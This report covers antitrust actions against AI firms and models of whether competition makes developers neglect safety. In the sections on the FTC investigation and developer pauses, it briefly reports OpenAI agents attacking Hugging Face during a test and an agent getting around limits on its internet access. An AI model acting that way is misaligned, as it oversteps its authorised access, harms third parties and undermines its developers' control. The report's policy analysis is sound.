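The British and German authorities also treated Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff as a merger. Britain's CMA had jurisdiction but cleared the merger because Inflection had been a weak competitor. Germany's Bundeskartellamt lacked jurisdiction because Inflection did too little business in Germany. Three authorities have therefore accepted that a company can in effect buy another by hiring its staff, but none of them stopped Microsoft.

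American companies have made larger deals of this kind since. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed technology from Groq, a chip start-up, and hired its chief executive and other key staff. Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face* describes the deal simply as a $20 billion purchase. The American duty to notify the government of large deals does not cover hiring, and usually covers a licence only if it is exclusive. In January 2026 Ferguson said that the FTC would examine whether companies were using such deals to avoid merger review. To undo one, the agency would have to persuade a court that hiring a team and licensing its technology together count as an acquisition under the Clayton Act. The court would also struggle to find a remedy, because it cannot order engineers to return to their old employer.

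### The Google search case

The Justice Department's 2020 lawsuit against Google over its search engine, brought under section 2 of the Sherman Act, is the closest American enforcers have come to breaking up a frontier developer. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, largely by paying Apple and other companies to make its search engine the default on their devices and browsers.

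In November 2024 the department proposed remedies, asking Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome browser and its stakes in AI companies that might compete with search, which would have included Anthropic. The department reasoned that chatbots could replace search engines, and that Google might use its investments to control the companies most likely to replace it. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would lower its value and make it harder to raise money. In March 2025 the department dropped its demand that Google sell the AI stakes, because a sale might have unintended consequences in a fast-changing industry. It instead asked for advance notice of Google's future AI investments, and still wanted Google to sell Chrome.

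In September 2025, Judge Mehta refused to order Google to sell Chrome over conduct that mostly predated ChatGPT. ChatGPT's success helped Google avoid a break-up. Mehta thought AI developers were better placed to challenge Google than any search company had been in decades, and he was reluctant to redesign a market that was already changing.

His order does cover AI products. Google may not sign exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine, Chrome, Google Assistant or its Gemini chatbot app. It may not withhold its app store from a phone maker that declines to install Gemini, or pay a company on condition that it does not offer a competing AI product. But Google may still pay for default placement, so it keeps the advantage of having more money than its rivals. It must also give qualified competitors some of its search data and supply them with search results. An AI developer with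 a serious plan to compete in search could qualify, and better search results would make its chatbot more useful.

Both sides have appealed. Google wants the appeals court in Washington to throw out the ruling that it broke the law. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reported in July that the enforcers want the court to uphold that ruling but stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. The states argue that Google could otherwise use the profits of its illegal conduct to pay to be the default search engine in future (Dreid, 2026, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). The judges will hear arguments in January 2027. Google and the enforcers were still preparing the transfer of data and search results at the end of October, according to Koenig's *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*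 (2026).

The same court will hear the FTC's appeal against Meta that month (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*). The FTC had tried to undo Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, but lost in November 2025 because the judge found that Meta no longer had a monopoly, given competition from TikTok and YouTube. The case is not about AI, but it shows how hard it is to break up a company after years of litigation in a market that keeps changing.

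### WhatsApp and YouTube

European authorities have moved faster against Meta over access to WhatsApp. In October 2025 Meta announced new terms for businesses that use WhatsApp. The terms barred companies whose main product is an AI assistant, while Meta's own assistant stayed in the app. In December, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the terms, and the European Commission opened its own case under Article 102, which prohibits abuse of dominance.

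Meta then offered to let its rivals back onto WhatsApp for a fee. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, said the fee was too high for competitors to survive, and on June 9, 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access while the investigation continued. Meta had five days to comply, according to Stan (2026), *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp AI rival access in 5 days*. The order can last until June 2029, and Meta could have to pay up to 10 percent of its annual revenue if it disobeys.

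The Commission can issue such interim measures only if it finds a prima facie infringement and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that their chatbots were straining its systems. Meta said it would appeal and complained that OpenAI and some of the world's largest companies would now get for free a product that European businesses pay for (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*).

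Meta has a point about who benefits from the order. It helps start-ups with new assistants, but it also helps OpenAI, which already has the best-known chatbot in the world. The order reduces Meta's power over distribution but does little to reduce concentration among developers.

In December 2025 the Commission also opened a case against Google under Article 102. The Commission is examining whether Google uses publishers' articles and YouTube videos for its AI products without paying fairly or letting the owners refuse, and whether it stops rival developers from training on YouTube videos. The second issue affects competition between models, because Google could train on a vast collection of videos that its rivals are not allowed to use. The Commission has no deadline for such cases.

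### Nvidia's sales and purchases

In December 2021, before the current AI boom, the FTC sued to block Nvidia's $40 billion acquisition of Arm, whose chip designs many of Nvidia's competitors also use. The companies abandoned the deal two months later.

The Justice Department has been investigating Nvidia's conduct since the Biden administration. Officials have asked about the company's acquisitions and investments and whether it has pressured customers, according to two people cited in NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?* reports that investigators have also looked into whether Nvidia offered more of its AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. Such an offer could shut out competitors when chips are scarce, because even a company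 with better networking equipment could not match it without chips to include. Neither the investigation nor the press reports about it prove that Nvidia made such offers.

In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Hugging Face's platform hosts more than three million downloadable AI models, and more than 200,000 companies use it. Justice Department officials have asked whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI". Because the two companies operate at different layers of the AI industry, the department would have to show how Nvidia could use the platform against its rivals.

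Nvidia might, for example, make models on Hugging Face run best on its own chips, a possibility that commentators raised as soon as the companies announced the deal. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has promised that the platform will support other companies' chips and that no one will have to use Nvidia's, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026). It would be easy to tell if Nvidia broke this promise by banning other chips, but much harder to tell if it just put less effort into supporting them. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

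France and China have also investigated Nvidia. In September 2025 the Chinese authority announced a preliminary finding that the company had violated conditions it accepted when it bought Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment.

### Musk's suits and a claim by users

Competitors and customers have also gone to court. Elon Musk's companies X Corp and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, sued Apple and OpenAI in Texas in August 2025. They claimed that an exclusive deal to build ChatGPT into the iPhone's software had protected Apple's position in phones and OpenAI's in chatbots, and had kept out rivals such as Musk's chatbot Grok.

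Apple left the case in September 2026 after a confidential settlement. OpenAI has asked for judgment without a trial, arguing that the arrangement was never exclusive. Musk's companies reply that a jury should decide whether it was (Koenig, 2026, *X Says OpenAI Can't Nix IPhone Placement Antitrust Case*). On November 17 the judge set the trial for March 15, 2027 and told the parties to expect it to last no more than three or four days (Infobae, 2026, *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk*).

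Musk has a second case against OpenAI and Microsoft in California. In May 2026 he lost the part about OpenAI's departure from its non-profit origins because he had sued too late. The remaining claims include antitrust objections to Microsoft's exclusive licence and exclusive supply of computing power, and to OpenAI's limits on its investors backing rivals. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* reports that the judge doubted these claims in June because of the "fierce competition" in AI, but asked for fuller arguments before deciding. A court could therefore rule on some of the partnership terms that the FTC only described.

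In a separate proposed class action in California, users of AI accuse the leading platforms of breaking antitrust law by collaborating. In November 2026 the judge refused to let SpaceX's AI business separate itself from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The ruling is procedural and does little to clarify which kinds of cooperation are legal, but the case shows that private plaintiffs are already watching for cooperation between developers.

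### The FTC's 2026 investigation of AI developers

On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. It had taken early steps in the investigation before OpenAI revealed in July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, according to a person cited in The Indian Express's *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. In October the FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, as Curi (2026) first reported in *Scoop*.

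The FTC enforces antitrust law, but press reports describe its investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI as falling under the ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in section 5 of the FTC Act. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, states that the investigation concerns risks to consumers, not the partnerships that the agency studied in 2024.

The legal tests in consumer protection cases differ from those in antitrust cases. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. A practice is deceptive if it misleads reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC does not have to define a market or show that the company has any power in it, so even a developer with 1 percent of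 the market can break this law.

The FTC's power to act against deceptive and unfair practices may be more useful for safety than a break-up. If a developer advertised safeguards that it did not have, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive, which would give at least some of the industry's voluntary promises legal force. If a developer released an agent that it knew might break into customers' systems, the FTC could argue that the release was unfair. The agency's power over an attack on another company during an internal test is less clear, because it would have to show harm to consumers. Ferguson seems willing to hold developers responsible, as he has said that AI is a tool and that companies should be liable for the harm their products cause. The FTC has not announced any finding against the companies.

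### Results so far

By late November 2026, no competition authority had broken up a frontier developer or forced a cloud company to sell its stake in one. The binding orders against Google and Meta concern how AI products reach users and do not make either company smaller. There is therefore no example yet to show whether a break-up makes a developer more or less careful.

| Measure | Layer | Result by late November 2026 |
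|---|---|---|
| FTC study of three partnerships | Cloud and models | Staff report; no finding on legality |
| British reviews of four partnerships | Cloud and models | Closed for lack of jurisdiction |
| German review of Microsoft–OpenAI | Cloud and models | Closed; too little business in Germany |
| Commission review of Microsoft–Inflection | Models | Dropped after the *Illumina* judgment |
| FTC scrutiny of hiring deals | Chips and models | Inquiry announced in January 2026 |
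| Google search case | Distribution | No sale of Chrome or AI stakes; ban on exclusive deals for Gemini; appeals pending |
| Commission order on WhatsApp | Distribution | Free access for rival assistants during the investigation |
| Commission inquiry into Google's use of content | Data and distribution | Opened in December 2025; no deadline |
| FTC suit over Nvidia–Arm | Chips | Purchase abandoned in 2022 |
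| Justice Department investigation of Nvidia | Chips and distribution | No lawsuit; questions about Hugging Face continue |
| Musk's Texas suit | Distribution | Apple settled; trial of OpenAI set for March 2027 |
| Musk's California suit | Cloud and models | Antitrust claims pending |
| FTC investigation of AI developers | Models | Subpoenas sent; consumer protection, not antitrust |

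## Whether competition makes developers neglect safety

No frontier AI developer has been broken up, so arguments about competition and safety rely on game theory, evidence from other industries, and how AI developers behave under current competition.

### The race to the bottom

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) sets out the usual argument for expecting a race to the bottom on safety, in which each developer cuts safety work because it fears that rivals will get ahead. Testing takes time and money, so if being first is valuable, a developer can get ahead of its rivals by testing less, which gives them a reason to test less too. Once they have all done so, their relative positions are roughly unchanged, but their products are more dangerous.

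Askell and her co-authors, then at OpenAI, call the pressure to neglect safety a collective action problem because all developers would be better off if all were careful, but each expects to do better by being less careful. A price war has the same structure. Antitrust law protects price wars because customers gain from them, but when developers compete by neglecting safety, the public can lose along with the companies.

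Suppose companies A and B can each be careful or cut corners, with these profits in billions of dollars:

| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A earns 3, B earns 3 | A earns 0, B earns 4 |
| A cuts corners | A earns 4, B earns 0 | A earns 1, B earns 1 |

In a simple model, two developers, A and B, each choose whether to be careful about safety or cut corners. If B is careful, A earns 4 by cutting corners and 3 by being careful. If B cuts corners, A earns 1 by cutting corners and 0 by being careful. A therefore earns more by cutting corners whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both cut corners and earn 1 each, though each would have earned 3 if both had been careful. Trust doesn't change this, because a developer that trusted its rival to be careful would still earn more by cutting corners.

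Suppose customers can tell when one company is less careful than the other, and enough of them leave the less careful one that it earns 2 instead of 4. Neither company then gains by cutting corners while its rival is careful, but each still loses by being the only careful one. If A thinks B will be careful with probability p, A can expect 3p from being careful and 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1, from cutting corners. A will therefore be careful if p is above one half. If the only careful company earned 0.5 instead of nothing, p would only need to be above one third.

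A penalty can work even if the companies don't trust each other. If a court or regulator imposed a penalty of 2 on any company that cut corners, the payoff for cutting corners in the original table would fall to 2 against a careful rival and −1 against a careless one. Being careful would still earn 3 and 0, so it would be the better choice in both cases.

Making the danger worse does not have the same effect as a penalty. Suppose there is no penalty, but if both companies cut corners, an accident costs each of them 2, leaving both with −1. A would now be careful if B cut corners, but would still earn more by cutting corners if B were careful, so each company would try to leave the careful work to the other.

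Real developers make such choices repeatedly, so a company that cheats this year may find that nobody cooperates with it next year. For this reason, Askell and colleagues think tables like these, which model a single choice, are too pessimistic. They also accept that being first may be worth little, since later companies can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They say drug companies, which also gain from speed, do not race to the bottom because regulation, lawsuits and customers already penalize them for unsafe products. The argument therefore applies to competition under weak rules, not to competition in general.

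### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a mathematical model of several teams racing to create the first very powerful AI. It works as follows:

1. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.
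4. If the winner's safety level is s, its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if another team succeeds.

The variable e measures hostility between the teams, which the paper calls enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster. A large µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.

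Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, both teams know these figures, and hostility (e) is 1, so each team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. The weaker team is therefore willing to abandon all precautions, which gives it a score (capability minus safety level) of 1.2. To stay ahead, the stronger team must keep its own score at 1.2, which limits its safety level to 0.3. It wins, and the probability of disaster is 70 percent. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If e were only 0.5, the leader could choose a safety level of 0.6, and the probability of disaster would fall to 40 percent.

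If each team knows only its own capability, it has to guess the other's. In the Nash equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own choice, each team sets its safety level at half its capability. The stronger team then has a safety level of 0.75 and wins by 0.75 to 0.6, with a 25 percent risk of disaster.

If the teams do not know even their own capabilities, both choose complete safety. Reducing safety by 0.01 would raise a team's probability of winning by 0.005. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the reduction adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster. This is an average loss of 0.005, which cancels the gain.

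With five such teams, each would win only a fifth of the time, so the expected loss from the same reduction is just 0.002. The reduction still raises the probability of winning by 0.005. Because winning is worth less as safety falls, the teams stop at a safety level of 0.4. Adding teams is dangerous here because each team's carelessness becomes less likely to matter, while the gain from reducing safety stays the same.

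The formulas in the paper also give the average risk of disaster over all the capabilities the teams might have. With µ = 2 and e = 1, the results are:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more risk in this model, but if µ is 10 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk falls from about 1.3 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak. Splitting a developer in two would probably raise the risk in this model, though not under every assumption.

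What developers should tell their rivals depends partly on how knowing each other's progress affects safety. A developer can explain how to repair a security weakness without revealing how close it is to its next model, but announcing its training schedule does reveal this, and antitrust lawyers also dislike such announcements. Sometimes safety information is hard to separate from information about progress. For example, a warning that a new model can hack into banks helps rivals prepare but also reveals how far ahead its developer is. Companies that agreed to slow down together would need to share a good deal of information about their progress to check that nobody was cheating.

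Knowing rivals' capabilities can also lower the risk. With two teams, µ = 1 and hostility of 0.5, the risk is 42 percent when everyone's capability is known and 56 percent when each team knows only its own. A team that learns it is far ahead has less reason to neglect safety. These percentages are not forecasts, because the model simplifies the competition. It has no customers, courts or regulators, and its race ends with the first success, whereas AI developers have been overtaking each other for years.

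### What later models change

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with even the smallest lead is certain to win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added chance to the race. In their model of two states racing for a dangerous military technology, the state that is ahead by k points wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−mk)), where e is the mathematical constant 2.718 and m measures how decisive a lead is. A state with a lead of 0.3 wins 57 percent of the time if m is 1, 86 percent if m is 6 and almost always if m is very large.

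Races are generally more dangerous when small leads are decisive, because cutting corners then does more to improve a developer's chance of winning. Emery-Xu and his co-authors also found that letting rivals see each other's capabilities is riskier than secrecy only in very decisive races. In the example they plot, this happens when m, which measures decisiveness, is above about 6. Below that, the benefit of discovering that a rival is far behind outweighs the danger of discovering that it is close.

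The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the danger of secrecy. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, partly because Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the United States hurried to build its own missiles. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. An AI developer that overestimates a rival could rush in the same way.

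It is hard to say how decisive a small lead in the AI race is. The lead passed quickly between developers in 2024, which suggests that small leads were not very decisive then. But if AI greatly speeds up its own development, a lead of a few months might matter far more than it does today. In that case, rivals could have good reason to share information about their progress now and stop later.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which either side can cause a disaster, not only the winner. This seems closer to AI, where many companies release models. Each side then has less reason to be careful, because its own precautions cannot protect it from the other side's carelessness. In one version, where the sides are maximally hostile and equally responsible for the overall risk, each chooses half the safety level it would choose if only the winner's precautions mattered.

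*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022) models competitors that can each deploy a technology now or wait until they understand its risks better. A competitor that is far behind tends to wait, because cutting corners would probably not be enough to win. A very hostile competitor that is only somewhat behind is more dangerous, since it may deploy a risky version to get ahead. The shared risk falls if that competitor catches up. A policy that helps smaller developers compete might therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on how far behind they are and how badly they want to win.

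Their model also shows how a safety improvement can increase the risk of an accident. Suppose a company can release a cautious model with a 2 percent risk of a serious accident or a more capable one with a 20 percent risk, and it chooses the cautious one. Researchers then halve the risk of the capable model to 10 percent. If that reduction leads the company to release the capable model instead, the risk of an accident rises from 2 to 10 percent. This effect, called risk compensation, disappears once the technology is safe enough. It is a reason to consider how developers will use a shared safety technique, but it hardly justifies keeping the technique secret.

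A leader can also offer its knowledge in exchange for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the lagging side gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can hold without outside enforcement, but only for some sizes of the gap between the two sides.

All three later models concern states. Companies can sue each other, lose customers or go bankrupt more easily than states can, and some people in the industry think this makes the whole argument wrong.

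### Why rivalry might reward safety

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that competition encourages safety when he rejected Dario Amodei's call for a coordinated slowdown in September 2026. He wrote that AI companies already face "significant liability" if their models cause harm (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). He also expects trust and alignment (whether a system does what its user intends) to become the main difference between competing products (Mathur, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, 2026). In his view, people will not want an agent that ignores their instructions, so a company that neglects alignment will lose customers to one that does not. Nvidia's Jensen Huang also thinks market pressure will hold companies to account (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety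 Concerns*, 2026).

Lina Khan, who wants much stricter antitrust enforcement than either man, supplied part of the legal argument as FTC chair. In 2023 she said AI had no exemption from existing laws. If those laws make companies pay for the harm they cause, they change the payoffs much like the penalty in the two-company example.

This argument is a good one when customers notice the defect. A business whose agent deletes its files will soon switch to a competitor's. A monopolist would have less to fear from annoyed customers.

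The argument is much weaker when the harm falls on people other than the developer's customers. Suppose that delaying a model by a month costs its developer $50 million and removes a 1 percent chance of an accident that would do $20 billion of damage. The delay is worth $200 million to society. But if customers would suffer only a tenth of the damage, they would pay at most $20 million more for the safer model, and the developer would do better to release without the delay. Making the developer liable for all the damage would give it a reason to wait, provided it could pay. If the company were worth only $4 billion, it could not lose more than that, and it would still not wait, because avoiding a 1 percent chance of losing $4 billion is worth only $40 million.

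The attack harmed another company, Hugging Face, during a test, before OpenAI's customers had a product to judge. Customers may even want a dangerous product. A model that perfectly follows its user's instructions is aligned in Zuckerberg's sense even if the user is a criminal.

Askell and colleagues also argue that customers cannot easily judge the safety of a complicated AI system, and that developers may not understand the risks themselves. Customers can learn from accidents, but this works poorly if the first serious accident is a catastrophe. They add that courts struggle with diffuse harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, because no single company clearly caused them.

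Meta's history supports both sides of the argument over whether liability makes companies more careful. In August 2026 the company agreed to pay about $18 billion to settle claims by dozens of state attorneys general that it had misled consumers about how its social media could harm children, according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026). That sum is large enough to make any company more careful. But the states sued over products that children had already used for years, so the prospect of liability had not prevented the dispute.

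### Inspections, hospitals and banks

The best evidence that competition can reward businesses for pleasing customers at the public's expense comes from vehicle emissions testing. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzes 28,001,355 tests at 11,423 private facilities in New York State. Drivers want their cars to pass, even when the public would want them to fail for polluting too much. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars more often, and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed.

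Less competitive areas might have had more polluting cars, so the researchers looked for signs of deliberate leniency. They found that competition made the most difference for cars whose test results were easiest to manipulate. It increased leniency more at new garages than at established ones, and less at garages whose customers were unlikely to leave. Each additional competitor had a smaller effect than the last, but leniency kept increasing up to the sixth.

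The state fixed the price of a test, so garages could not attract customers by charging less. AI developers can, which gives them another way to compete. But cheating also occurs where companies set their own prices. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research linking fierce competition among carmakers to more cheating on emissions.

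The companies that test models may be the closest parallel in AI. If a developer can choose and pay its own evaluator, evaluators have the same reason to be lenient as the garages had. Bennett and colleagues cite a similar result from finance, where a third bond-rating agency's entry led to higher ratings. Having more evaluators, which Zuckerberg favours, may therefore be less useful than stopping developers from picking the most lenient one. A test that is hard to fake would also help, as it did for cars.

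Evidence from hospitals is more favorable to competition. Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, in *Death by Market Power* (2013), studied a reform that let patients of England's National Health Service choose their hospital from 2006. The government gave patients information about quality and fixed the price of each treatment, so hospitals could not compete on price. The economists compared 162 hospitals before and after the reform. Death rates and lengths of stay fell more where hospitals had more rivals nearby, and costs did not rise.

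An earlier English reform had a different result. In the 1990s hospitals negotiated prices with public purchasers, who could see how long patients waited but had little information about how many died. Propper, Burgess and Gossage, in *Competition and Quality* (2008), found that competition shortened waiting times but was associated with more deaths after heart attacks. The hospitals had reduced waits at the expense of care that purchasers could not easily judge.

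The two reforms differed in their pricing rules as well as the information they provided, so publishing safety results might not have been enough. Still, the comparison suggests that AI developers will compete more on safety if customers can tell which products are safer. This should work for common failures, such as invented facts or leaked data. It is harder for catastrophes that have not yet happened, because there are no cases from which to calculate a developer's rate, whereas a hospital treats enough patients each year to have a death rate.

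Research on banks has reached conflicting conclusions. Keeley's "Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking" (1990) argued that competition had made American banks more reckless by reducing the profits they stood to lose. For example, a bank that expects $100 million in future profits would reject a policy with a 90 percent chance of earning it another $8 million and a 10 percent chance of ruining it, because the expected gain is $7.2 million and the expected loss is $10 million. If new rivals reduced its future profits to $40 million, the expected loss would fall to $4 million and the bank would accept. Keeley found that in the 1970s and 1980s, banks with more market power, measured by their stock market value relative to their assets, held more capital to absorb losses.

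Boyd and De Nicoló, in "The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited" (2005), pointed out that borrowers take risks too. A bank with few rivals can charge higher interest, and borrowers who owe more may take bigger risks to repay their loans. Less competition can therefore make the bank's loans riskier. Their result is theoretical, but it shows that Keeley's mechanism need not determine whether competition makes banks riskier.

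A frontier developer resembles Keeley's bank if it has valuable future profits to protect. Investors have valued the leading developers at hundreds of billions of dollars, so those companies have a great deal to lose from a disaster that destroys them. A smaller developer that is running out of money has much less to lose. The comparison also fails if future profits depend on staying ahead of competitors, because a cautious company could then fall behind and lose them.

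### What AI developers have done

AI developers have worried about a race for years. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI warned that the last stage of developing very advanced AI could become a race without time for adequate precautions. It promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building such AI first. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, thinks commercial pressure now threatens such commitments, and points to the developers' huge valuations and the pay they offer leading researchers. These are signs of fierce competition, but they do not show how competition affects safety work.

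Changes in the developers' safety policies are more direct evidence. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards dangerous models need. OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first check that any adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, would announce the adjustment, and would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

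In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it could not make its models adequately safe. Under version 3.0 of the policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model behaves similarly when it can see its rivals, taking less care over safety as its lead shrinks. A company can reason this way without being greedy, because if a rival will soon release an equally dangerous model, pausing alone may prevent little harm and put a less careful company in front. But the same reasoning is convenient for a company that wants to keep going, and every developer can use it at once. The policies show that competition has weakened what developers promise, but not that any developer ran fewer tests as a result.

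Developers have also slowed down without waiting for their rivals. Zuckerberg says Meta delayed its Muse AI agent for several months to work on safety and security, without asking others to do the same. In August 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI said it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Anthropic said the same month that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access, and the press reported that it had shelved the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

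These pauses are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the race argument, in which a careful company gains nothing by acting alone. Each company had its own reasons to stop, since an agent that escapes its developer's control can damage the developer too, and another attack would have invited lawsuits and regulation. Meta's delay is weaker evidence, because the main account of why it delayed comes from Zuckerberg, who was arguing against coordination at the time.

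Most pauses of known length lasted weeks, but some safety researchers want a delay that might last a year or more. A year may be too long for a company that could manage two weeks, particularly if its investors expect it to stay near the front. OpenAI's pauses also followed actual incidents. A company would find it harder to stop alone because of a danger it suspected but could not yet prove.

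## Which remedies would help safety and which would harm it

Breaking up AI companies could make AI safer or more dangerous, depending on what exactly a government breaks up.

### Four kinds of concentration

People who call the AI industry concentrated may mean any of four things:

- There are few frontier developers.
- A few companies control the chips and cloud computing that developers need.
- Companies own shares in each other, or one investor owns shares in several rivals.
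- A few companies control distribution to users.

A remedy can change the number of developers, their ownership, their distribution or their suppliers without changing the other three. The European Commission's order on WhatsApp opened a distribution channel without adding a developer. If a court made Microsoft sell its stake in OpenAI, the ownership link would end, but OpenAI would still be committed to buying Microsoft's cloud services. If the court instead split OpenAI in two and gave its shareholders shares in both halves, there would be one more developer, but Microsoft would own part of each and both would still need Nvidia's chips.

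Increasing competition can also reduce safety. For example, an investor with stakes in two rival developers has less reason to push either of them to move faster. A competition authority would object to that, but someone worried about a race between developers might welcome it.

### The case for few developers

A few companies can reach an agreement more easily than many. Suppose each developer is 90 percent likely to join a pacing agreement, whatever the others do. The probability that they all join is 73 percent with three developers and 53 percent with six. When there are fewer developers, inspectors also have fewer companies to get to know.

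Each additional frontier developer is another company that could lose control of a dangerous model or let someone steal it. If each of three developers has an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one will is 5.9 percent. With six developers, it is 11.4 percent. But if having more rivals led each developer to halve its risk, six would be no more dangerous than three. Developers that use similar methods may also share flaws, in which case an extra developer adds less risk than this calculation suggests.

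A developer with few rivals can delay a model without losing many customers, and it can spend its higher profits on safety research. It could also spend them on larger models or dividends. Market power doesn't itself give a developer a reason to be careful, so it is most likely to help safety when a regulator or owner insists that the developer use the extra time and money for that purpose.

### One project instead of several

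In the extreme case there would be only one developer. A US congressional commission has called for a "Manhattan Project" for AI, named after the government programme that built the atomic bomb. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar examine the idea in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do practically any job a person can.

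A single Western project would have no Western competitor to race against. Davidson and Hadshar accept this, but they think governments could also reduce racing by regulating several developers. Competitors also have reasons to publish safety research and look for faults in each other's systems, which a sole developer would lack.

The effect on a race with China is harder to predict. If the project combined all the American developers' computing power, the United States might get far enough ahead to slow down later without losing its lead. But China might combine its own developers in response, and the American project might become bureaucratic. Politicians who had created the project to beat China would also struggle to stop it.

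A single project could protect its models with the government's best defences, but it would attract more determined thieves. It might also have so many staff and buildings that it would be no easier to protect than several smaller companies.

Davidson and Hadshar conclude, with great uncertainty, that a single project is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power. The disagreement is partly about which danger is greater. They put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent. Someone who put it at 50 percent might accept much more concentrated power to slow the race, if a single project would in fact slow it.

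Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* sets out a plan for governments to share control of such a project, modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Members would ban frontier training outside the project. The project would then have a temporary monopoly, so it could slow down for a few months when AI began to improve very quickly.

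The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to settle ordinary matters alone. Releasing a model would require two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the nine founding countries. Each founding country would also hold part of the model's encrypted weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run.

The plan's author has since become more hesitant about it, after coming to think that ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to solve alignment. If they do, there is less reason to create a monopoly.

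A pause does not require a monopoly, because a government can order five developers to stop almost as easily as one. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a proposal for the United States to pause frontier development for a month once AI passes certain thresholds, and to invite other countries to draft treaties. The number of developers matters much less when the law requires a slowdown than when companies have to agree on one.

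### Market concentration and political power

Market concentration depends on how customers divide their spending among companies. Political power is concentrated when a few people can make decisions for everyone else without needing anyone's consent.

A market can become more concentrated without giving a few people more power, and vice versa. The project modelled on Intelsat would have the highest possible score on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which measures market concentration, but several governments would share control of it. Five equal developers would score much lower, but if the army bought all its AI from one of them, that company's executives could become very powerful. The index would also stay the same if a developer replaced its engineers with AI that obeyed only the chief executive.

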